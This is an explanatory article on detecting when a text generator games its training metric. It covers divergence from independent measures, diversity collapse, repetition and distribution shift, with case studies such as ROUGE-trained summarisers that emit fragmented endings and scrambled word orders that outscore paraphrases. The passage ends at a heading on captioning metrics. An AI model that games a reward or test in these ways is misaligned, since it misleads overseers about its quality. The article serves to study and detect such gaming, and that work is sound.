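# Detecting that a generator is gaming its metric through disagreement with independent measures

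## Fixed scoring rules and the signs that a generator is exploiting one

A generator is a model that writes text such as summaries, translations, captions, answers or computer programs. It games its metric when it raises its score without improving the text, or while making it worse. The metric stands in for human judgement because human evaluation is slow and expensive. When researchers use the metric only to compare finished systems, its flaws mainly add error to the comparison. But when they train the generator on the metric, or keep only the outputs that score well, they strengthen any writing habits that raise the score, whether or not those habits help readers. An early example is a 2017 summariser trained on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Human readers found it the least readable of the systems they compared.

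A fixed scorer is a scoring rule written in advance that stays the same while the generator changes. Examples include word overlap with a reference text, a readability formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, a parser that accepts or rejects a sentence, and a set of tests for a program. Such rules take little compute and give the same text the same score every time, but any loophole in them remains throughout training. Neural metrics such as COMET, a network trained to predict human ratings of translations, are learned rather than written, but they are also fixed when their weights are frozen. Some of the best evidence on selection by metric comes from them.

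### Three ways to optimise against a scorer

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes several outputs for each input, the scorer gives each one a number, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more probable. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, train story-writing models with a version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. The credit for output $y_i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's average:

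$$A_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R(x,y_j)$$

They also analyse an idealised update, which maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current generator $\pi_t$. Its solution is $\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ sets the step size. With a fixed scorer, $R$ is the same function at every step, so $T$ steps multiply up to

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T\beta R(x,y)}$$

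Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, the generator as it was before optimisation. Quality enters the expression only through $R$. An output that the base model almost never writes can come to dominate the generator's outputs if it scores a little higher and training runs long enough. Anchoring the penalty to the base model instead of the latest generator stops the exponent from growing with $T$.

In best-of-N selection, the generator draws $N$ outputs for one input, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ optimizes the metric more strongly, but the generator's weights don't change, so the selected output is always one it could already produce. An output with a one-in-a-million chance will rarely appear among 16 draws.

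A translation system in use has no reference translation to compare with, which rules out choosing by plain word overlap. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, gets round this at decoding time, the moment when the model produces its text, by treating the candidates as references for one another. From a pool $C$ it returns

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C} \sum_{y' \in C} M(y,y')$$

where $M$ is the metric. The winner is the candidate that most resembles the rest of the pool, as $M$ measures resemblance.

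### Counting shared words

Many fixed scorers count n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. Let $c(g)$ be the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the candidate and $r(g)$ the number of times it occurs in the reference. The overlap is

$$m_n = \sum_g \min\big(c(g),\,r(g)\big)$$

Dividing $m_n$ by the number of n-grams in the candidate gives precision, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall. ROUGE-n, which researchers use mainly for summaries, is either recall or F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 equals $2m_n$ divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. ROUGE-L replaces $m_n$ with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

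BLEU, the standard overlap metric for translation, starts from precision. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, combined the precisions $p_n$ for runs of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4}\tfrac14\log p_n\Big),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

In the second formula, $c$ and $r$ are the total lengths of the candidates and of the closest references. The minimum in $m_n$ and the brevity penalty $BP$ close loopholes that the designers could foresee. Against the reference "The cat is on the mat", the candidate "the the the the the the the" has a naive precision of 7/7, which the minimum reduces to 2/7. The two-word candidate "of the" has perfect precision against a 16-word reference that contains the phrase, but the brevity penalty multiplies its score by $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009.

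Plenty of loopholes remain. Take the reference "the cat sat on the mat" and two candidates, a fair paraphrase (A) and a scramble (B).

| Score | A: "a cat was lying on the mat" | B: "the cat the mat on sat" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 12/12 = 1.00 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 4/11 = 0.36 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| BLEU, one- and two-word runs only | 0.44 | 0.63 |
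| ROUGE-3 F1 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.00 |

Candidate A shares four words with the reference ("cat", "on", "the", "mat"), and the two texts have thirteen words in total, so its ROUGE-1 score is twice four divided by thirteen, or 8/13. Candidate B, the scramble, uses exactly the reference's words and scores 1. Each candidate shares two word pairs with the reference, but A is one word longer, so B also scores higher on ROUGE-2. Suppose a base model is a million times more likely to write A than B. Under the idealised update above, with ROUGE-1 as the reward, the two become equally likely when $T\beta$ reaches about 36, and B is more likely beyond that point.

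The ranking reverses only at three-word runs, and checking longer runs catches this scramble but not others. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) pointed out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that anyone can cut a translation between adjacent words that do not form a matching pair, shuffle the pieces, and lose no matches. A candidate of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $(k-b)!$ such orderings. Candidate A has 120, including "on the mat lying cat was a", which has the same ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3 as the original. The paper's 18-word example had 40,320, and some translations in a 2005 evaluation had more than $10^{73}$.

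A generator can score high even if its output doesn't depend on its input. Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, searched training captions for the single sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if used as the answer to every item in a test set. On a collection of video captions, "A man is playing" scored 30.6, or 64% of the 47.9 scored by the best system of the time. On CIDEr, a captioning metric that also measures overlap but gives more weight to rare n-grams, the same sentence scored 0.15, or 19% of the best system's 0.78.

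### What makes a measure independent

An independent measure is a metric, judge or human rating that played no part in training or selecting the generator. ROUGE-2 meets that definition when ROUGE-1 is the reward, yet it still scores the scramble above the paraphrase, an ordering any reader would reject at a glance. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and ROUGE-2 nearly does, so both score the scramble too high.

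The optimised metric can be written as $M = Q + E$ and the second measure as $M' = Q + E'$, where $Q$ is the quality both are supposed to track and $E$ and $E'$ are their errors. Selecting for high $M$ favours outputs with high $Q$ or high $E$. If the errors are unrelated, $M'$ can rise only through $Q$, but if they are positively correlated, $M'$ rises along with $M$ even when quality does not improve. Keeping the second measure out of training is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because its degree of independence also depends on how weakly $E'$ correlates with $E$.

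In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use "metric interference" to mean evaluating outputs with the metric that shaped them, or a related one. They generated 20 candidate machine translations from English into Chinese and used COMET to select among them by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Compared with the model's ordinary output, COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21 and chrF, which counts shared character runs, fell from 43.23 to 39.75. These scores alone are ambiguous because human evaluators in earlier studies preferred translations chosen this way, so part of the COMET gain may be real.

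For single translations, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change more than 70% of the time when the improvement came from swapping a small model for one ten times its size. When it came from using COMET to select translations, they agreed on about 63%, and for roughly a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Selecting with BLEURT, another neural metric whose scores correlate with COMET's at 0.75, also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though less. The same distortion appeared when COMET was compared with human ratings, which is hard to explain if chrF alone was at fault. The effect was weaker when a metric was used only to filter the training data.

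An LLM judge, a language model asked to rate or compare outputs, can be gamed too. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose translations from Chinese into English, its rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Some researchers now use separate metrics for selection and evaluation. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one neural metric, COMETKiwi, only to choose among samples, then evaluates the results with five other metrics and, for English to Japanese, with human raters. One of the five, XCOMET, is closely related to COMETKiwi, so on the evidence above, its agreement with COMETKiwi deserves less weight than the human ratings and the overlap metrics.

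### Divergence

Let $\bar M$ and $\bar I$ be the averages of the optimised metric and an independent measure over the same inputs, with higher meaning better on both. The changes from the base model are

$$\Delta M = \bar M(\pi) - \bar M(\pi_0),\qquad \Delta I = \bar I(\pi) - \bar I(\pi_0)$$

Divergence means that the metric improves over the base model ($\Delta M > 0$) while the independent measure does not ($\Delta I \le 0$). Both changes are measured from the base model's scores because the base model may also have scored poorly on $I$. The two scales usually differ, so most of the information is in the signs of the changes. Dividing each change by the spread of the base model's scores makes the sizes roughly comparable.

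Divergence is the only one of the four signs that refers to quality directly, but it can take time to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provoked reward hacking, the reinforcement-learning name for metric gaming, with rewards biased towards certain wording or towards self-praise. After some training step, the biased reward kept climbing while a reward without these biases levelled off or fell. That step varied a good deal between runs, so a single comparison early in training can easily miss the divergence. Some of the affected models also lost little on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, so an independent measure has to cover the task that the model was trained on.

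Measures also often disagree for reasons other than gaming. In the 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues examined, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had edited its output, and they wrote "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott". BLEU explained 14% of the variation in human adequacy ratings with that entry included and 87% without it. Caglayan and colleagues scored people's image captions against other people's captions of the same pictures. The human captions scored 19.5 BLEU, while a captioning model scored 30.3. A generator could therefore lose ten points of BLEU by learning to write more like a person. When the independent measure is an overlap metric, a fall in it is weak evidence of gaming until someone reads the outputs.

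### Diversity collapse

A generator that has found a high-scoring pattern tends to reuse it. In diversity collapse, its outputs, for one input or across many, become much more alike than the base model's. The constant caption is the most extreme case. A reader who sees one output at a time may never notice the collapse.

Three measures are in wide use. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2, the number of different words or word pairs in a set of outputs divided by the number of words. The usual general form is

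$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\#\,\text{different }n\text{-grams}}{\#\,n\text{-grams}}$$

For single words this is the type-token ratio. "A rose is a rose" has five tokens and three types, so its ratio is 0.6. Longer texts run out of new words, which drags the ratio down. The moving-average version (MATTR), which Covington and McFall devised in 2007 and a page by Covington Innovations explains, computes the ratio in a window of about 100 words, slides the window along one word at a time, and averages:

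$$\text{MATTR}_w = \frac{1}{L-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-w+1}\frac{\text{types in words } i \text{ to } i+w-1}{w}$$

where $L$ is the length of the text and $w$ the window. Self-BLEU, from Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, scores every output in a set $S$ against all the others as references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}\big(s,\;S\setminus\{s\}\big)$$

A higher self-BLEU means that a generator's outputs are more alike. Zhu and colleagues trained six early text generators on image captions. The one with the highest four-gram BLEU on held-out text (0.355, against 0.305 for plain likelihood training) also had the highest self-BLEU (0.848, against 0.583). Choosing by BLEU alone would have selected the most repetitive of the six. However, the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a report that self-BLEU is weak at detecting mode collapse, the older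 name for a generator settling on a few outputs.

Text length can change a diversity score without any gaming, so it is the first cause to rule out. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that distinct scores drop sharply as sentences lengthen, in film subtitles as well as in artificial text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found the same effect when it compared human-written news articles, averaging 452 words, with their first three sentences. The sum of distinct-style ratios for runs of one to four words was 2.64 for the full articles and 3.04 for the openings. MATTR moved only from 0.856 to 0.837, but it also failed to separate human summaries from machine ones. Self-BLEU depended little on length. Other measures favour long texts, so *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each story's diversity only among stories with the same word count.

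Low diversity can also predate the optimisation. The 2015 conversation study started from a model trained with ordinary likelihood and no metric as reward, and four stock replies such as "I don't know" made up 32% of that model's responses to film dialogue. Comparing with the base model helps avoid blaming optimisation for low diversity that was already there, but it doesn't account for tasks where outputs should be similar, such as giving ten correct answers to one factual question.

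### Repetition rate

Repetition rate looks inside a single output. It is the share of n-grams that have already occurred in that output, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) gives it as

$$\text{rep-}n(y) = 1-\frac{\#\,\text{different }n\text{-grams in }y}{\#\,n\text{-grams in }y}$$

"The report is clear and the report is clear" contains six four-word runs, five of them different, so its repetition rate is 1/6, or 0.17. For a single text, this rate is one minus distinct-n, so a rise in repetition and a fall in pooled distinct-n may be the same change counted twice.

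Repetition is most useful as a sign where the scorer rewards each occurrence of something. Clipped overlap metrics stop rewarding a phrase once it has appeared as many times as it does in the reference, whereas a parser that checks sentences one by one will accept the same good sentence every time. Measuring repetition takes little enough compute to run on every output, which helps explain why it is still used. In 2026, Motwani and colleagues reported n-gram repetition as their check for reward hacking, with 13.58 for a model trained on a static rubric against 11.51 for its base model. They also reported that reward climbed while win rates stalled. *SAGA* (2026), a project on Nordic-language text, makes repetition part of a three-part alarm with numerical thresholds.

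Contracts, recipes, song lyrics and step-by-step instructions repeat phrases for good reason, and longer outputs have more chances to do so. A repetition rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for reference texts of the same kind and length. A low rate doesn't rule out gaming either. The scramble "the cat the mat on sat" repeats no word pair, and its distinct-1 is 5/6, the same as the reference's.

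### Distribution shift

A language model would find that scramble very improbable, which is the idea behind the last sign. Distribution shift is movement of the outputs away from reference text, or from what the base model would write. The simplest measure is the average log-likelihood per token under the base model:

$$\ell_0(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_0(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

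A sharp fall in the probability that a separate fixed model assigns to a generator's text suggests that the text is garbled or alien. A rise also needs attention, because bland and repetitive text is easy to predict. Zhu and colleagues measured this probability for their generators' outputs. During pretraining, the generator whose outputs scored highest assigned the lowest probability to the real test data, because its outputs were all plausible but covered too little of the range of real text.

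KL divergence takes in both failures. It averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over outputs of the optimised generator:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big] = -H(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the generator's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are. KL grows when outputs become improbable under the base model and also when the generator narrows to a few probable outputs.

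However, all successful training moves the distribution, so a large KL shows how strongly the generator was optimised but not whether its outputs improved. In best-of-N sampling, if the scorer gives every output a different score and draws rarely coincide, selection produces a KL of about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 for 16 draws. This is the same whether the scorer is an excellent judge of prose or a rule that rewards the letter "e".

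MAUVE compares a collection of outputs with a collection of human texts. It turns each text into a vector with a language model, sorts the vectors into clusters, and counts how each collection spreads over the clusters. Call the resulting proportions $Q$ for the outputs and $P$ for the human texts, and mix them as $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

$$\big(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\;e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

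trace a curve, where $c$ is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under it, and equals 1 when the two spreads are identical. It can register strange text and missing variety alike. A change of topic or house style lowers it too, with no loss of quality.

The average number of words per output, compared with the base model and the references, is the crudest measure of shift and often the quickest to check. It picks out scorers that reward coverage without penalizing padding, as ROUGE recall does. *Removing Biases from Trainable MT Metrics by Using Self-Training* (2015) traced this problem in translation to human judges, who often preferred longer translations. Metrics trained on their judgements came to weigh recall above precision, and a system tuned on such a metric produces very long translations. A longer answer may simply contain more of what the user asked for, so someone needs to read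 the added words before treating the length as evidence of gaming.

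## Summaries trained on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), from Salesforce Research, describes the summariser that readers found the least readable. It is a recurrent neural network that reads a news article and writes a summary one word at a time. The researchers trained one version on New York Times articles and another on 287,113 CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose human-written summaries averaged 53 tokens. People rated only the CNN and Daily Mail version.

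Summarization networks were usually trained to predict each word of a reference summary from the reference words before it. Paulus and colleagues saw two problems with this. In use, a network has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and this training gives it no practice at that. An article also has many acceptable summaries, but the training favours only the one in the dataset. ROUGE tolerates some rephrasing and reordering, so they trained on it directly. They also warned that a system can raise such a score without its summaries becoming more readable or relevant.

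### Self-critical training

Their method, the self-critical policy gradient, has the network write two summaries of each article. One, $y^s$, is a random sample from the network's word probabilities. The other, $\hat y$, takes the most probable word at every step. With $x$ as the article and $r$ as the ROUGE-L score against the reference, the loss is

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},\,x)$$

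Lowering the loss makes every word of the sample more probable when the sample outscores the other summary, $\hat y$, because the bracket is then negative, and less probable when it scores worse. The score of $\hat y$ serves as the baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. Because the same number multiplies every word's log-probability, a garbled ending becomes more probable along with a good opening whenever the whole summary outscores $\hat y$.

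A second version mixed this loss with the ordinary likelihood loss:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_{ml},\qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

The weight looks lopsided because the two losses differ greatly in size. The likelihood term was meant to keep the output close to natural language while the reward pushed up ROUGE.

For the human evaluation, Paulus and colleagues picked 100 test articles at random. Crowd workers saw each article, the reference and the competing summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

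| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only (base model) | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone made the measures diverge clearly. ROUGE-L rose by 3.59 points and ROUGE-1 by 2.86, while readability fell by 2.58 points and relevance by 0.82. ROUGE-2 also rose by almost a point, although it was not the reward, so anyone using it as the independent measure would have concluded that the training had worked.

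The mixed model kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain and got the best ratings of the three. Its lead over the base model is only about 0.3 on each scale, and the paper gives no error bars, so that improvement is uncertain. The pure reward lowered readability by about nine times as much. The paper's abstract presents the reward-only model's ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 alongside the mixed model's better human ratings, without distinguishing the two models.

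### Why broken endings score well

One of the test articles is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The base model's summary scored 41.58 on ROUGE-1, the mixed model's 44.00, and the reward-only model's 50.00. That last summary opens with two sound sentences, taken almost word for word from the article. The third is "Button has out-qualified." Two sentences later comes "Lewis Hamilton has." The text ends:

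> The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .

According to Paulus and colleagues, short and truncated sentences towards the end were the most common readability problem in this model's output.

The reference for this article reports that Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race of the season. The fragments reuse most of those words, largely in the same order, which is all that ROUGE-L measures. A count by hand, ignoring punctuation and treating hyphenated words as one, gives these F1 scores:

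| Part of the summary | Words | Longest shared sequence | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences | 27 | 10 | 20/86 = 0.23 |
| Down to "Lewis Hamilton has" | 40 | 18 | 36/99 = 0.36 |
| Whole text | 51 | 20 | 40/110 = 0.36 |

The first group of fragments raises the score by more than half. The last eleven words add two matches, "race" and "in", which are just enough to pay for the extra length. (In training, placeholder tokens stood in for names, so the exact values would have been slightly different.)

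A general rule lies behind this. With an F1 score of $F = 2m/T$, for $m$ matches and a total length of $T$, adding $k$ words that bring $j$ new matches raises the score whenever

$$\frac{2(m+j)}{T+k} > \frac{2m}{T}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{j}{k} > \frac{F}{2}$$

At the reward-only model's average ROUGE-L of 39, added words raise the score if more than about one in five matches the reference summary. Words such as "in", "the" and "and" appear in many summaries, so a generator has a fair chance of raising its score with them even when they add no information. Finishing the sentence would often require rarer words, which are less likely to match, and ROUGE has no term that rewards grammar.

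Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence. The same rule may explain this. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset are only about 16, so padding raises the score once roughly 8% of the added word pairs match.

A repetition check would have found little here. The team had noticed that reference summaries almost never contain the same three-token sequence twice, so they blocked the network from repeating one at test time. As a result, none of the three models' summaries repeat a three-token sequence, including the unreadable one above.

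### A question-answering check

Two years later, in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger base model and a very different independent measure. They hide a name in a sentence from the reference or the article, then test whether a question-answering model can recover it from the summary alone. One metric is the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the other is the probability the model gives to the right answer.

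Training with ROUGE-L as the reward raised ROUGE-1 from 42.24 to 45.62 and ROUGE-L from 37.44 to 41.60. The answer-overlap score fell from 14.91 to 13.64, and the confidence score from 40.12 to 37.90. ROUGE-2, which had risen in the 2017 experiment, fell from 17.78 to 16.30. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles. Their readability ratings dropped from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, and their relevance ratings from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries typically began sensibly and became meaningless as they went on.

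The question-answering metrics correctly showed a decline but understated it. They fell by 6% to 9%, close to the 6% drop in relevance, while readability fell by 70%. That makes sense, since these metrics test whether information is present, and a name can be recovered even from a barely readable sentence.

Scialom and colleagues also checked which automatic scores tracked the 2017 human ratings. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.13 with readability. A language model's estimate of how natural the text was, a form of the distribution-shift check, reached 0.21, and the best question-answering metric reached 0.33. These correlations are too weak for any of the scores to replace the raters on individual summaries.

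The replication also weakens the case for mixing likelihood into the loss as a remedy. All of the reward-trained models in this study used a mixed loss, including the one that scored 2.14 for readability. Changing the reward helped more. Two other models were trained on rewards that combined ROUGE-L with both question-answering metrics. One reward weighted the three metrics equally, and the other used weights fitted to human ratings, which gave ROUGE relatively less influence. The two models scored almost the same on the fitted combination (136.43 and 136.40), but raters gave the equally weighted model 5.94 for readability and the other 6.96. Scialom and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavier weight on ROUGE.

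### The same summariser with two rewards

ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly well when researchers average its scores over many articles. Reinforcement learning requires a metric that can tell a good summary from a mediocre one of the same article, which is harder. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, tested this on human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 articles. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from -1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two of its five. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 picked out as good, 39% met that standard, and ROUGE-L did no better.

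They then trained a reward model on those ratings and compared three systems that summarise by copying sentences. Five people rated the systems' summaries of 30 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| NeuralTD | learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |

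The human ranking is the exact reverse of the ROUGE ranking. Böhm and colleagues attribute the top ROUGE score to length, because other researchers had found that longer summaries score higher in this range. They also found redundant sentences in four of the 30 ExtAbsRL summaries, which raters gave only 1.2 on average. Redundancy can't explain much of the gap, because leaving out those four would raise the system's average only to about 1.7, still far below the others.

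These three systems differ in more than their rewards, so the ranking alone doesn't show that ROUGE training caused the poor ratings. In a cleaner test, Böhm and colleagues took the version of ExtAbsRL that rephrases the sentences it extracts and changed only the reward used to train the extractor. With ROUGE-L as the reward, ROUGE-1 was 40.9 and the human rating was 1.75. With the learned reward, ROUGE-1 fell to 39.2 and the rating rose to 2.20. Raters scored the learned-reward summary higher for 75% of the documents and the ROUGE-L summary higher for 15%. The number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two. The sample was small, with 20 articles and three raters, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

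### Choosing the best of 2,048

All of these experiments compare finished models, so they don't show whether a little optimisation against ROUGE helps before more of it does harm. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, examined this by varying the strength of selection. The team used Reddit posts and the short summaries that their writers had added. They applied best-of-$N$ selection by ROUGE, with $N$ as high as 2,048, to a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained on those summaries. Paid labellers then judged whether they preferred the selected summary to the human-written reference. This was a stress test of the metric, since computing ROUGE requires a reference that new posts would lack.

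The labellers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked and then declined. When a reward model trained on human comparisons selected the summaries instead, preference peaked later and at a substantially higher level. But when the team used reinforcement learning to train much harder against an earlier version of the reward model, that model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

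Stiennon and colleagues measured the strength of selection by its KL divergence from the unselected model. The best-of-N formula for it follows from a short argument. Rank all the summaries the model could write by score, and let $u$ be the share of its probability that lies below the chosen one. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. Therefore

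$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

Selecting the best of 2,048 samples gives a KL divergence from the starting model of 7.62 minus 1.00, or about 6.6, whether the selection uses ROUGE or the reward model. The final model of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning on human feedback, had a KL of 18, so it had moved much further from its starting point than any of the ROUGE selections. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

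ROUGE can also raise a false alarm. On the Reddit posts, the human-feedback models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones when each generated its most probable words. A researcher using ROUGE as the independent measure would have seen the reward rise and ROUGE fall, which meets the definition of divergence, even though people preferred the human-feedback models' summaries.

### Disagreement without gaming

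Stiennon and colleagues also took pairs of summaries written by the same model and counted how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one the labellers preferred, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE and a labeller agree | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, supervised | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, supervised | 56.9% | 70.8% |
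| 6.7 billion parameters, human feedback | 49.9% | 60.4% |

None of these models was trained to maximise ROUGE, so the first column can't show ROUGE being gamed or breaking down under optimisation. The labellers also agreed with each other less on the last model's summaries, although that figure has a standard error of almost six points. One explanation is that the summaries had become more alike in quality, which made it harder to agree on which were better.

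Earlier work on summary metrics had run into the same difficulty. Maxime Peyrard reported in 2019 that automatic metrics disagree strongly when they rank high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) reran his experiments in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* and found the same disagreement within any narrow band of scores, high or low. They suggest that summaries in a narrow band are hard to rank because they resemble one another.

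The arithmetic supports them. If the errors of two metrics are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between the metrics is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q^2$ is the variance in quality across the summaries and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of each error. With a quality variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8. If the summaries become so similar that the quality variance falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2, although neither metric has changed. As generators improve and their outputs bunch together, some disagreement of this kind is to be expected.

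Bhandari and colleagues' explanation cannot account for the 2017 result. Metrics that have merely stopped correlating disagree in both directions, so raising one should leave the other's average roughly unchanged. But readability fell by 2.58 points in Paulus and colleagues' experiment and by 4.93 in the replication. Something in the training made the summaries worse, and the fragments show what it was. An independent measure that stays flat while ROUGE rises is much weaker evidence of gaming, because Bhandari and colleagues' explanation would cover it.

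### ROUGE as a reward for newer models

The Salesforce network had to learn English from its training articles. Language models now write fluently before they are trained on ROUGE, which might be expected to protect them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train two small Qwen2.5 models on ROUGE-L. The open-ended tasks were explaining things to Reddit users, following instructions and writing longer texts, not summarisation. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

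| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| Reward model trained on human ratings | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Supervised training on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Both models were rated lower after training on ROUGE than before it. For the smaller one, the share of answers rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to 9%. Starting with a fluent model was evidently not enough to make ROUGE a useful reward.

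Supervised training, shown in the last row, has no score to exploit, yet it lowered the judge's ratings even more. The references included Reddit posts and the output of an older language model, and GPT-4 may have rated Qwen's original style higher. Training on ROUGE-L could therefore have lowered the ratings by making the model imitate those references, without any gaming of the metric. Li and colleagues also warn that LLM judges favour long answers, which can distort comparisons between rewards.

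*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2026) uses ROUGE as the held-out check rather than the training reward. It trains models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles, with the neural metric BLEURT as the reward. Its main method scores each sample by its resemblance to the model's other samples. For comparison, the paper also tests ordinary GRPO, with BLEURT measured against the human reference. This training had opposite effects on two models.

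| Model | BLEURT, before and after | ROUGE-L, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.626 → 0.687 | 0.361 → 0.478 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.641 → 0.726 | 0.230 → 0.167 |

Mistral had the larger gain in BLEURT and lost more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L. Both metrics compare the summary with the same reference, yet the outputs moved closer to it by BLEURT and further from it by ROUGE-L. A generator exploiting BLEURT would produce this pattern, but so would good paraphrasing, and the study has no human ratings of the summaries to distinguish the two.

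Ichihara and colleagues also trained both models with random numbers as the reward, a control that most such studies lack. Random rewards give a generator nothing to exploit, yet Llama's ROUGE score fell from 0.362 to 0.329 and Mistral's from 0.231 to 0.226. Mistral's drop under the BLEURT reward was more than ten times its drop under random rewards, so the BLEURT reward itself probably caused it. A drop of about 0.03, the size of Llama's under random rewards, could have come from the training procedure alone.

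## Image captions trained on SPICE and CIDEr

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in a sentence. In COCO, the usual dataset, each of about 123,000 pictures has at least five captions by different people, so a scorer can compare a new caption with several descriptions. Metrics built for this task include CIDEr (2014) and SPICE (2016), whose designers discussed how a generator might game them.

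### How SPICE and CIDEr score a caption

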